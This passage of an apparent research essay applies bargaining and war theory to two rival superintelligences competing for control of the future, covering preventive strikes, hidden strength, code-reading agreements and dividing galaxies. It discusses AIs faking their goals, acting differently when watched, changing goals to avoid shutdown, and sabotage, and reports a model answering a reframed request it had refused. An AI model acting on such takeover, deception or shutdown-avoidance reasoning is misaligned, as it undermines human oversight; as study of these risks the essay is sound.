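A leader that is pulling away could keep the odds where they are by sharing its improvements with the follower, which is unusually easy for AIs because research discoveries can be copied. If the odds are currently even and a war would reduce each AI's payoff by 0.05 of the stake, the leader could then expect a settlement worth between 0.45 and 0.55, while a war today would give it 0.45. It would rather keep its discoveries and take 0.85 or more later, so it will share them only if it believes that the follower would otherwise strike. The follower would also need to know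 that the leader wasn't holding anything back.

A rising state may also avoid a preventive war by making the prize smaller. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, ask why states keep trade barriers that cost both sides money. In their model, a rising state can remove a barrier and enlarge the market that both compete for, but a larger market is also more worth fighting over. Keeping the barrier for a time may therefore preserve the peace. This works only if the barrier reduces the value of trade enough and the rising state prefers a poorer peace to a war over a richer market. They use the model to interpret relations between the United States and China before and after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. A rising AI could similarly hold back technologies that a war would destroy, but it could hardly make the universe less valuable to its rival.

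The declining side could try to slow its rival down without starting a war. Liu and Wen cite work by Schram, who found that low-level conflict can solve the commitment problem if it slows the shift in power. Between AIs, this might mean sabotaging each other's research or computing power. Sabotage wastes resources, but it could be better for both sides than a full war, as long as the rising side didn't treat each act as the start of one.

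### Bargaining over power itself

The AIs might still be able to trade things that help to win wars, even though a concession like the Finnish islands weakens a side in every later negotiation. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, two states bargain over territory, and the more territory a state holds, the more likely it is to win a war. They never fight as long as small concessions change the odds only slightly. The stronger state takes a little at a time, always leaving the weaker one just as well off as if it had fought.

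This result differs from the earlier argument, in which even an eight-year decline could cause a war, because the weaker state in Fearon's later model can refuse any concession that would shift power too quickly. An AI has no such veto over a rival that improves through its own research, because the rival doesn't need its consent.

Concessions that shift power suddenly are more dangerous than those that shift it gradually. If taking a mountain pass would give a state a sudden military advantage, the other side may fight rather than give it up. In Fearon's version, a jump in power of any size can cause a war if both sides are patient enough. Powell finds this result fragile because it assumes that the cost of war becomes negligible compared with the whole future. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of the stake, the jump has to be about as large as that fraction to cause a war. The AIs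 could therefore divide ordinary computing power, which comes in many small units, more safely than an irreplaceable factory that only one of them could hold.

Goldstein argues that an AI's right to improve itself would be especially hard to bargain over, since any compromise that allowed limited self-improvement would also allow a limited shift in power. He sees no obvious compromise. Under Fearon's later model, there might be one if the AIs could release improvements in small steps and measure the effect of each. But Goldstein also thinks that AI abilities may emerge suddenly and unpredictably, in which case a small improvement might cause a large shift in power.

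The most direct version would be a freeze under joint monitoring, in which both AIs stopped growing or grew only at an agreed rate. Goldstein recommends something similar for people and AIs, with better measurement of what AI systems can do and a cap on improvements. A cap on chips would probably be easy to check, since chips are physical objects in buildings, but a cap on ideas would be much harder to check, and ideas might matter more in an intelligence explosion. The AIs would also need time to set up the monitoring, and the odds of winning a war would keep shifting in the meantime. A merger would not need a cap, but it would also be vulnerable at the start of the transfer.

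### What the history of states suggests

Preventive motives have been common in wars between great powers. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders accepted a serious risk of a general war partly because they feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Still, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive probably didn't cause the war by itself but made Berlin much more willing to risk it.

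The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 also had more than one cause. Fearon uses it to illustrate private information, but Goldstein, drawing on the political scientist Jack Levy, lists the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway among the sudden shifts in power that made war more likely. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and the strike did not become a full war. This suggests that a declining side may be able to remove the source of a shift in power without trying to conquer its rival.

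The American debate over preventive war against the Soviet Union may be the closest precedent for a leader with a temporary advantage. The United States did not attack while it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949, but the idea outlasted its monopoly. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring it indefinitely might drive the country to war or to dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government might have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

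Powell treats this as an example of the other motive mentioned earlier, the burden of holding off a rival indefinitely, since Eisenhower seems to have believed deterrence would work. In Powell's model, if both sides are patient, at least one of them prefers to attack when a war would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they spend guarding against each other. If a war would destroy 10% of the two AIs' combined resources and each had to spend 12% of its own on defence for as long as they coexisted, one of them would do better to fight even if the odds of winning never changed.

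The United States found deterrence bearable and kept the peace for decades, which is some evidence that a shrinking advantage need not lead straight to war. But it had years to find out whether it could live with a nuclear rival, and it could still retaliate after the rival grew. A leader whose advantage might disappear in three weeks would have to decide sooner and on less evidence, and the loser might be left with no deterrent.

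### What the debate about states and AI adds

Researchers disagree about how likely states are to attack each other over AI, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end, according to Patell and Guest. Patell and Guest expect real adversaries to be uncertain whether AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on its way to getting one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy them. Adversaries might also expect the advantage to be temporary. These doubts make it easier for the United States to demonstrate restraint, because it would only need to lower its adversaries' fear below the level at which they would choose war.

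The condition at the start of this section gives a rough idea of that level. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning today, a war would cost each side 0.05, and the sides would share the gains from peace equally. The state thinks its chance of winning will either fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.5. It does better to strike if it puts the probability of the fall above about 13%. If it gave even odds to each of the three things that Patell and Guest list, and treated them as independent, the probability of all three would be 12.5%, just low enough for peace. Modest reassurance or bad news could then matter a great deal.

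Two superintelligences would probably be less uncertain than governments about the first two questions, and they would have little reason to trust each other on the third. Doubt about whether a rival can win helps keep states from attacking, and two AIs might have less of that doubt.

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter on how people and AIs might cooperate, argues that if a military came to believe that a person or an AI was about to take over the world, it would have an interest in destroying that actor first. This holds even if the takeover is impossible. Governments could therefore start a war over two rival AIs before either AI had decided anything.

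Goldstein's argument about people and AIs is more pessimistic than the argument about states because he expects one side to keep getting stronger. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves, so humanity would be the declining side throughout. He adds that fast shifts in power are worse than slow ones because they give the declining side less time to build up its own power, find allies or reach an agreement. Two superintelligences would both have these sources of growth, so his argument about a continuing shift in power applies only where one of them grows faster, but his point about the speed of shifts applies in full.

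### Unseen third parties

The models so far include only sides known to exist. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, asks what happens when an agent can't be sure who else might act. Dam starts from the Dark Forest argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilisation should immediately strike any other it detects. Dam examined 16 treatments of this choice and found that ten assume a fixed set of players.

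In Dam's model, an agent that wants to survive for as long as possible has located another and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. There may be other agents that it hasn't observed, and they can attack it, strike the agent it has located, or help it. They may also react to what it does, after a delay that depends on how far away they are. Dam asks how likely such interference has to be before the choice that looks best without it stops being safe.

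The worked example has three steps, and the rival is known to attack in the second and third. The agent has a 90% chance of surviving a step with no attack. The rival's attack destroys the agent 99% of the time, and the agent's strike destroys the rival 90% of the time. If nobody else acts, the agent can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it holds back, a gain of 0.722 steps from striking. Unseen agents could reverse this result by destroying the rival and helping the agent if it holds back, but attacking it if it strikes. In the worst case, striking would then leave the agent with almost 0.9 fewer expected steps than holding back.

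If w is the probability that unseen agents act, striking is sure to be better as long as (1 − w) × 0.722 is at least w × 0.9, so w can be at most about 0.445. Above that threshold, some beliefs about what the unseen agents would do make another choice better. With the same rival, the threshold falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over 200. Dam proves that it is always below one half if unseen agents could be near enough to reply at once. It rises if they are far away, reaching 0.768 over six later steps if no reply could arrive before the fifth.

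Dam gives an example in which striking protects an agent from others that it doesn't threaten. The strike reveals the agent to a weak attacker, which attacks first. A stronger attacker, now less sure that its target will still be there, uses its only attack elsewhere. In one such case, the agent could expect to last 4.87 of seven steps if it struck, against 1.97 if it did nothing. An agent therefore can't assume that drawing attention to itself is bad, or that unseen agents would punish an aggressor.

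A probability above the threshold means only that facts about the located rival can't establish that the strike is right, whatever one believes about everyone else. The strike may still be right. The same limit applies to collaboration and to doing nothing, and Dam recommends no course of action. The result doesn't apply to an agent that knows every other choice would destroy it.

Unlike Dam's agents, a misaligned AI might care more about its share of the universe than about how long it survives, and might accept a greater risk for a larger share. The rival in the worked example is also certain to attack, whereas the target of a preventive strike may only drive a harder bargain later, so the leader has less to gain from striking and the threshold would normally be lower. But the Earth is easier to search than the stars. A leader that had looked inside most large data centres could be fairly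 confident that no third superintelligence was running, though less confident that none would appear in the next few weeks or that its rival had no hidden copies. It would also have to consider visible human governments and armies, whose reaction to a war between AIs might be just as hard to predict.

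## Would transparency between the AIs remove the causes of war?

Two AIs can also go to war when neither is gaining on the other, because one may underestimate its rival. If they could prove their strength to each other, this cause of war might disappear. Superintelligences should find this easier than governments, since an AI can copy itself, show its code and run detailed simulations. But an AI that proves its strength may also reveal where to attack it, and even if both sides know who would win a war, either could still break an agreement.

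### How hidden strength causes war

Suppose A makes B one offer, and they fight if B refuses it. B is either strong, with a 0.6 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.2 chance. B knows which, but A doesn't. Each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, so war is worth 0.55 to a strong B and 0.15 to a weak one. B accepts any offer worth at least as much to it as war.

A has only two offers worth considering. If it offers 0.55, B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 0.45. If it offers 0.15, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.85, but a strong B fights, and that war is worth only 0.35 to A. Compared with the higher offer, the low one gives A 0.4 more if B is weak and 0.1 less if B is strong. A therefore does better on average with the low offer if it thinks B is more than 20% likely to be weak.

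If war costs each side c, the low offer loses A 2c against a strong B, and the threshold becomes

2c / (0.4 + 2c).

With c at 0.01, A gambles if it thinks B is more than about 5% likely to be weak. With c at 0.15, the threshold is about 43%. (The formula holds up to a c of 0.2, above which a weak B would accept nothing at all.)

If A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, it makes the low offer, and war follows half the time. A knows the offer may start a war but takes the risk because a weak B would accept so little. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would announce the same thing to try to raise its share from 0.15 to 0.55.

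The leader could face this problem if it didn't know how far behind the follower was. Suppose capability doubles every week and the follower is three weeks behind, or only one if it has stolen some of the leader's methods. Under the simplest version of the odds used earlier, the follower's chance of winning is 11% if it is three weeks behind and 33% if it is one week behind. With the same costs of war as before, the leader does better to gamble on a low offer if it thinks the three-week gap is more than about 31% likely.

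### Ways of proving strength

An AI could make copies of itself and let its rival examine them until the rival was satisfied. Clifton suggests this mainly as a way of showing which commitments an AI has made, but a copy could also reveal how capable the AI is and how much it minds fighting. An AI could also redesign itself to make its goals easier to read. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) opens with a story in which an AI does this to reassure programmers who might otherwise turn it off.

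The AIs might also simulate a war, or fight a real one over a tiny part of what they own. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025), a paper on what AI agents could gain from the ability to forget, mentions two precedents. In the first, which the paper calls apocryphal, Italian generals of the fifteenth century compared the numbers, strength and positions of their troops and agreed on who had lost. In the second, the Battle of the 300 Champions, two Greek states each sent 300 men to fight on behalf of their armies.

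Suppose each mock battle has the same odds as the war itself, and A initially thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. If they fight one battle and B wins, A thinks B is 25% likely to be weak, so it still makes the low offer. After ten independent battles, A switches to the high offer if B has won at least five. A strong B wins at least five about 83% of the time, and a weak B only 3% of the time. Ten mock battles would therefore prevent most of the wars, but only if B used its best weapons in front of A. If B fought with ordinary weapons, A would learn little about the ones B was keeping back.

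### When silence gives weakness away

When B can prove its strength, an optimistic argument from economics, usually called unravelling, implies that A will learn that strength whether or not B offers proof. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and A treats any silent B as average, at 0.4. A B at 0.5 or 0.6 then gains by proving its strength. This lowers the average among silent Bs to 0.3, so a B at 0.4 gains by proving its strength too, and then so does a B at 0.3. In the end only the weakest B stays silent, so A knows B's strength in every case and has no reason to gamble.

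The argument works only if B gets a better deal by proving its strength. In the example with one offer, a strong B gets 0.55 whether it fights or proves its strength and settles, because A takes all the gains from peace. If the AIs instead divide those gains equally once both know B's strength, a strong B that proves its strength gets 0.6, so it has a reason to do so.

Unravelling can still fail when disclosure is costly, when one side isn't sure whether the other can prove anything, and in some cases even without either problem, according to research reviewed in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023). Two AIs that are a few weeks old seem likely to doubt each other's ability to prove things. If 30% of strong Bs are too opaque to prove their strength, and strong and weak are equally likely at the start, war still happens 15% of the time,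 compared with 50% if no strong B can prove its strength.

The ability to prove strength can also cause wars that would not otherwise happen. Suppose A initially thinks B is 15% likely to be weak. This is below the 20% threshold, so if B cannot prove its strength, A makes the safe offer and there is no war. Now suppose 70% of strong Bs can prove their strength, and do so to get 0.6 instead of 0.55. About 37% of the Bs that stay silent are then weak, which is above the threshold, so A makes every silent B the low offer. The strong Bs that could not prove their strength fight, and war happens about a quarter of the time.

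This is a simple example of Clifton's warning that partly improving disclosure could make conflict worse. An AI that can't prove its strength may be safer when other AIs can't be expected to prove theirs either.

### Secrets that lose their value when shown

B may also have a good reason to withhold information even if it could prove all of it. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which B's army is either strong or weak and has a weak point in one of two places. A could make a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war, but is deterred by the risk of choosing the wrong one. But any inspector who sees enough of B's army to judge its strength also learns where the weak point is.

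Suppose a sneak attack on the right place would reduce B's payoff by 0.1. If a strong B lets the inspectors in, it gets 0.6 in the settlement and then loses 0.1 to the attack, leaving it with 0.5. Fighting is worth 0.55, so a strong B refuses the inspection. A, thinking B is probably weak, makes an offer that leads to war. Both sides would have preferred a settlement without the sneak attack.

A hidden weapon causes a similar problem. Suppose the follower is strong only because it knows of a flaw in the leader's software. If it reveals the flaw, the leader repairs it, and the follower's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Even saying that such a flaw exists would tell the leader what to look for. Schlegel and Sun compare this to a spy who wants to sell the KGB a list of American agents. The KGB won't pay until it has checked the list, and once it has read the names it no longer needs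 to pay. They think generals with secret weapons or plans for surprise attacks keep their bases closed for the same reason.

Arms control has the same difficulty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states have to choose between transparency and security, because monitoring thorough enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement may also help its rival to attack. The cap on chips suggested earlier would be easy to check, but inspections would give the rival a list of the data centres. A follower that relied on hidden copies of itself to deter an attack would have a worse problem, because showing the leader where the copies were would destroy the deterrent.

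An AI could reveal its strength and hide its weak point, if it could separate the two. Clifton notes that unravelling works again in this case, but that limiting what a rival learns may be difficult. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an example of a contest in which publicly revealing either everything or nothing gives the defender an average payoff of 0.5, while revealing only the facts that help the defender raises it to 0.75. But they point out that the best choice of what to reveal can be very hard to compute.

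Mattsson and colleagues prove a related result about contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. Working out the best attack can take a long computation, but once the attacker knows the best defence, the rest is much easier to split among many processors and finish quickly. This supports the worry that a defender can't explain its defences without helping the attacker. This problem matters less between two superintelligences, because each could probably work out the best attack by itself. They should worry more about revealing facts that calculation can't uncover, such as the location of a particular copy.

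### Agreements between programs that read each other

Besides revealing facts, AIs might show each other the code that determines what they will do. Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* how this could bring peace even when each side would do better by attacking, no matter what the other does.

Suppose two evenly matched AIs could equally share a universe worth 1. If one attacks by surprise, it wins with probability 0.7, and any war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. Peace is worth 0.5 to each. A surprise attack is worth 0.65 to the attacker and 0.25 to its victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0.45. Each AI does better by attacking, whether or not its rival attacks. Both therefore attack and get 0.45, although both would have preferred peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

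In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Suppose A's program keeps the peace if B's program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. If B submits the same program, there is peace, but with any other program B gets at most 0.45. Neither side gains by changing its program, so peace is an equilibrium even though the two interact only once.

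Tennenholtz proved a much more general result. Any outcome that the players could reach can be an equilibrium if it gives each of them at least as much as the others could hold it down to. The players' programs do this by carrying out their parts of the outcome and punishing anyone whose program differs from the expected one. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar result about conditional commitments, which Clifton's list of causes relies on. Its model avoids the circular reasoning that such conditions can cause, and also lets each player decline to commit and play the game as it stands.

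Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it compares the text of the programs rather than their behavior. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) points out that it cooperates only with an exact copy. Two programs written to keep the peace would fight if one of them contained an extra line. Two AIs from different developers would be unlikely to write the same text independently, so they would have to agree on it first.

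Alternatively, each program can simulate the other and respond to what it does. This could go on forever, with A's program simulating B's, which simulates A's, and so on. A program can avoid this by cooperating unconditionally with some small probability and otherwise doing whatever its opponent does against it. The chain of simulations then eventually ends with a program that cooperates, so each program before it cooperates too.

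*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs which only simulate each other can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can unless they share a source of random numbers. Simulation can also fail if a program detects that it is being simulated, because it could then cooperate in the simulation and attack in reality. Superintelligences might be very good at detecting simulations, which would make this method less reliable for them than for simple programs.

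### Conditional disclosure

These results assume that the players know each other's strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton extended them to players with private information and found a possible answer to the problem of the hidden weak point. Clifton calls it conditional disclosure: an AI reveals its private information only if the other side is bound to use it as agreed.

In the formal version, each AI first binds itself to a device, which is a rule or program that controls both what the AI reveals and what it does. The devices can respond to each other:

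1. Each device checks whether the other AI's device is the one it expects.
2. If it is, the device reveals its owner's private information and carries out its owner's part of the agreed plan.
3. If it isn't, the device reveals nothing and acts in whatever way leaves the other AI worst off.

In the example with the weak point, a strong B would reveal its strength and its weak point, but only to an A whose device had ruled out the sneak attack. They could then divide the stake 60–40 in B's favour, or hold a lottery for all of it in which B has the same chance of winning as it would in a war. Neither AI gains by choosing a different device, because it would learn nothing and face punishment.

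DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the AIs can reach any efficient outcome in this way, as long as each gets at least what it could secure against a rival that punished it and kept its own secrets. However, Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, found that when players cannot prove what they reveal, conditional commitments can support only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying about their private information.

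In the first example, this restriction makes peace impossible if A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. A weak B would claim to be strong if that got it a larger share, so a peaceful deal has to give both kinds of B the same share. A strong B needs at least 0.55, which leaves A with at most 0.45, but A can get 0.55 on average by going to war. If B can prove its strength on agreed terms, a strong B could get 0.6 and a weak B 0.2. Both kinds of B would do better than in a war, and so would A, which would keep 0.6 on average.

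The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each AI must be able to prove all its private information, and proofs must be impossible to fake. The devices must control what the AIs do, and each device must be able to read the other. Both AIs must start with the same estimate of how likely each possible secret is. They also need a shared source of random numbers, but this doesn't require a trusted third party, because they could both watch the same natural process.

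Even if all this holds, the theorem shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. Many other outcomes, including wasteful ones, are also equilibria, and the AIs still have to settle on one. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that several outcomes might each seem fair, so the AIs could still make incompatible commitments.

They also describe a program that would put the theorem into practice without requiring exact copies. It simulates the other program and cooperates if that program reveals its information and cooperates in return. With a small probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally, which ends the chain of simulations. A cheat can exploit this, but if ε is 1%, it can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. A smaller ε would reduce this gain but make the chain of simulations longer.

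### Inspecting a rival and then forgetting

An AI that shares its code may reveal private information before it has learned anything in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AIs could keep the code that makes decisions separate from the code that holds private information, and share only the decision-making code. A neural network may not divide cleanly into these two parts.

Another proposal is a sealed box in which each AI puts a copy of itself. The two copies can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world. They work out what the AIs' devices would reveal and do, and report only that. If a copy tries to send out anything the other AI's device withheld, the box deletes everything inside. A follower might use the box to prove that it had at least 50 hidden copies without revealing where they were.

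Schlegel and Sun illustrate the same idea with an imaginary pill that lets people choose which memories to lose and proves to others that they have taken it. Before a war, each country would send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals would negotiate a settlement based on who would win, then forget what they had seen. Because neither country could use the visit to plan an attack, neither would need to hide its secret weapons. For AIs, forgetting could mean deleting the instance that made the inspection.

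The ability to forget can help the side that forgets, even when there is no danger of war. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Dai, a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days. The customer values the good the same on both days, and that value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper who remembers a sale on the first day will raise the price on the second, so the customer is less willing to buy on the first day, and the shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average over the two days. A shopkeeper who forgets charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average over the two days. Similarly, a rival might have less reason to hide things from an AI that could prove it would forget what it had learned.

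Forgetting can also make an AI a tougher opponent. In another example, a buyer offers $4,000 for a carpet and the seller asks for $10,000. Normally each would hold out for a while, hoping to convince the other that it would never give way. If the buyer visibly stops keeping track of how long they have been arguing, there is an equilibrium in which the seller gives in immediately, because waiting can no longer change the buyer's mind. This example assumes that only the buyer can forget; if both AIs refused to remember each other's resistance, neither would have a reason to give way.

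A sealed box needs hardware that both sides trust. The closest thing today is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Outsiders can verify which program is running inside. Schlegel and Sun describe defences for such environments, but they also cite successful attacks, including some that exploit the timing of memory operations, and a superintelligence would probably find attacks that people haven't thought of. Two AIs could build a better box together, as they would build a common successor, but each would have to be sure that the other hadn't left a way in. Each could also keep a second copy of itself outside the box that remembered everything else it knew, and compare the two copies' versions of events.

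### Forged proofs and unreadable minds

An AI might show its rival one program and run another. This can't happen in Tennenholtz's model, where the submitted program determines the player's action. DiGiovanni and Clifton regard it as a serious obstacle in practice, because an AI has to prove that the code it has shared is the code it runs.

In the story by Miller and colleagues, an AI changes its goals to win people's trust, having decided that a fake change would probably be discovered. Years later, it wonders whether its earlier self secretly installed a mechanism to restore the old goals and then altered its memories to hide this. After searching itself, it judges the risk too small to justify destroying itself. If an AI can't be sure that its own goals will last, its rival has even less reason to be sure. As the AIs in the story grow more capable, they also put more resources into convincing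 their allies that they are trustworthy, whether or not they are. Greater intelligence would therefore make AIs better at both checking each other's goals and faking their own.

Current AI systems are far from readable enough for these agreements. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that both AI systems and human institutions lacked the necessary transparency and ability to bind themselves. A network's commitments might be spread across its parameters, and they doubted that separately trained AIs could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical and may produce incompatible versions. Developers in a race have little reason to plan for their AIs to read each other.

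Secure hardware has made more progress. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's Hopper chips slowed them by no more than 7%. Users can also check a model's cryptographic fingerprint before sending it anything sensitive. But the fingerprint only identifies which network is running, not its goals or what it would do in a crisis.

Watching a model's behavior doesn't settle this either. The models in the nuclear benchmark described earlier often gave a different answer when asked the same question again, so one answer doesn't reliably predict the next. A superintelligence would presumably be more consistent, but it might also behave differently if it knew it was being watched.

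Models also have trouble telling what people intend. Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic released in September 2026, for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they instead said that a coworker was targeting them and asked what to expect, it described the tactics. Anyone who wanted to use the tactics could ask the same question. A superintelligence would be better at judging intentions, but it would face a rival that was better at lying, and a message proves little about its sender's goals.

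### When better information makes matters worse

Even if none of these difficulties arises and one side can prove its strength at no cost and without revealing anything else, that side may end up worse off than if it could prove nothing. Mattsson and colleagues show this in a game where the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. Each cell of the table gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's.

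| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

If the attacker can't tell whether the defender is strong or weak, a major attack is worth 0.5 to it on average, a minor attack 1.5 and no attack 1. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2. Suppose the defender has an AI adviser that knows its strength and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the adviser reveals this, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker therefore treats silence as a sign of weakness and makes a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. On average, the defender's payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, even though its adviser is competent and shares its goals.

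Unravelling happens here too, but it harms the side that can disclose. Uncertainty had protected the weak defender by making a major attack too risky. A weak follower might likewise survive only because the leader thinks it could be strong. Making both AIs transparent would prevent the wars that start when the leader underestimates a strong follower, but it would also remove the uncertainty that protects a weak one.

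The defender would do better if it could bind its adviser in advance never to reveal anything. Without that commitment, silence isn't credible, because a strong defender would always want to reveal its strength. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), which studies more generally a party that can choose whether to show evidence to another, also finds that in some equilibria this party is worse off than if it had no evidence.

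Private information can also do harm. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, an adviser privately tells the defender something useful. The attacker doesn't learn what was said, but it knows the defender will be better informed and chooses a different strategy, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. An AI known to have excellent intelligence about its rival could therefore end up worse off if the rival changed its plans in response.

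Transparency also makes threats more believable. Miller and colleagues discuss an earlier suggestion that an AI might deter an attack by changing its goals to value revenge and showing its rival the change. A rival that could read the AI's code would know the threat was real. But if both AIs did this before reading each other's code, each would face an opponent that wanted revenge more than peace.

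### What transparency leaves untouched

Two AIs could still fight even if both knew who would win, because they might be unable to bind themselves to an agreement. In the earlier example of the ten-sided die, both countries knew the odds of a war, so neither had anything to disclose, but B had no reason to accept the roll because nothing bound A to honour the result.

A mock war meant to settle the dispute has the same weakness. The AIs might agree to fight over 1% of what they own and let the winner take everything, which would destroy perhaps a hundredth as much as a full war. But the loser would still have the other 99% of its forces. Herodotus reports that the Battle of the 300 Champions left three survivors, that both states claimed victory, and that their full armies then fought.

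Readable code helps more than knowledge of each other's strength, because it can show what an AI will do as well as what it could do. If A's code rules out attacking after it loses a roll, and A can't change the code without B noticing, B can accept the roll. But an AI that can rewrite itself can show its rival only its present intentions. To rely on the agreement, B would have to watch A indefinitely or help build a successor that neither could alter.

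Shifts in power can also cause a war between AIs that hide nothing. A preventive strike doesn't depend on a mistake about present strength, and openness about research could even provoke such a strike. In the earlier example, a state kept the peace when it saw only a 12.5% chance that its chances of winning would fall steeply. If it could inspect its rival's laboratories and learned that the decline was certain, it would do better to strike.

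## Can control of the future be divided?

A shift in power or a hidden weapon could start a war even over a prize that the AIs could easily have shared. An indivisible prize raises a different worry. If only one AI can control the future, there seems to be nothing to offer the other.

In the basic example, both sides prefer any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 to a war. If the whole stake has to go to one side, A's share can only be 0 or 1, and neither is in that range. Two equally strong rivals would face the same problem unless war cost at least one of them half the stake.

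The stake doesn't have to be perfectly divisible for some division of it to fall within the bargaining range. If it comes in six equal pieces, at least one division falls inside a range 0.2 wide, whatever the odds of winning. If the range is only 0.02 wide, 51 pieces are enough.

### Why Fearon doubted that stakes are indivisible

Fearon doubted that stakes are indivisible, mainly because states can pay each other or trade one issue for another. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The war happened anyway, so being able to pay doesn't guarantee a deal.

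Fearon blames such failures mostly on domestic politics. He contrasts the Congress of Vienna, where rulers traded territory fairly freely, with the negotiations after the First World War, when nationalism had made such trades much harder.

Other researchers think indivisibility matters more. Powell cites Hassner, who argues that people often see sacred places as indivisible and that disputed land comes to look less divisible the longer a dispute lasts. Goddard thinks divisibility depends on how each side justifies its claims while bargaining. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* uses evolutionary and cognitive research on religion to argue for a more hopeful view of these conflicts. On any of these accounts, two AIs that are a few weeks old should find it easier to divide things than states do, because they have no long dispute behind them and have not promised voters the whole of anything.

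### Powell's argument that the real problem is commitment

In Powell's argument, war is already a kind of lottery. A gets the prize with probability p, B gets it with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of its value. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Drawing lots with the same odds would be worth p to A and 1 − p to B, which is better for both as long as d is more than zero.

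Powell compares this to a dispute over a contract. If both parties would have about the same chance before an arbitrator as in court, they will prefer arbitration because it costs less. But arbitration is of little use if the loser can ignore the result and go to court. He concludes that there are only two rationalist explanations for war, private information and commitment problems.

The argument assumes that the two sides agree about the odds. But if they disagreed so much that they refused a fair draw, they would also refuse an even split of a divisible prize.

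### What two AIs could split

Most of what two superintelligences would want can be divided into many pieces. *What is a "value handshake"?*, an explainer on bargains between superintelligences, suggests that two AIs with incompatible goals might divide the universe according to their military strength.

Galaxies would be convenient units for dividing space between two AIs. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that limits on fighting tend to hold at lines both sides recognise without discussion. A coastline is such a line, whereas one drawn halfway across an island would look arbitrary. Goldstein worries that people and AIs might have too few of these landmarks in common, but two AIs could use the gaps between galaxies.

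The AIs might also want different things from the same galaxy. Suppose 80% of a galaxy's value to A comes from the energy of the stars and 20% from the matter, and the reverse is true for B. Splitting both resources evenly would give each AI half the value it could get from the whole galaxy, but giving A all the energy and B all the matter would give each 80%.

Sometimes one object could serve both sides' goals. If A wants machines that prove theorems and B wants as many spheres as possible, they could build spherical machines. Even if these worked only 90% as well as the best design, A would get 90% of what it wanted and B would get all of what it wanted.

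A border in space would be harder to enforce than to draw. If B promised to stay out of a galaxy ten million light years away, A couldn't learn of a violation until at least ten million years after it happened. The AIs would need to send some means of enforcement along with the settlers.

### What is harder to split

The Earth is a tiny part of the reachable universe, but at first it would contain every factory and launch site. An AI that controlled it alone could decide who left and what they took with them.

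Suppose two equal AIs agree that A will control the Earth and B will get 60% of the galaxies in return, leaving A with 40%. War would cost each of them the equivalent of 10% of the galaxies. If holding the Earth raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, A can expect 80% from war, twice its share under the deal, so it has good reason to break the agreement. A would keep only a deal that gave it at least 80%. That would leave B with at most 20%, less than the 40% it could expect from fighting before A takes the Earth.

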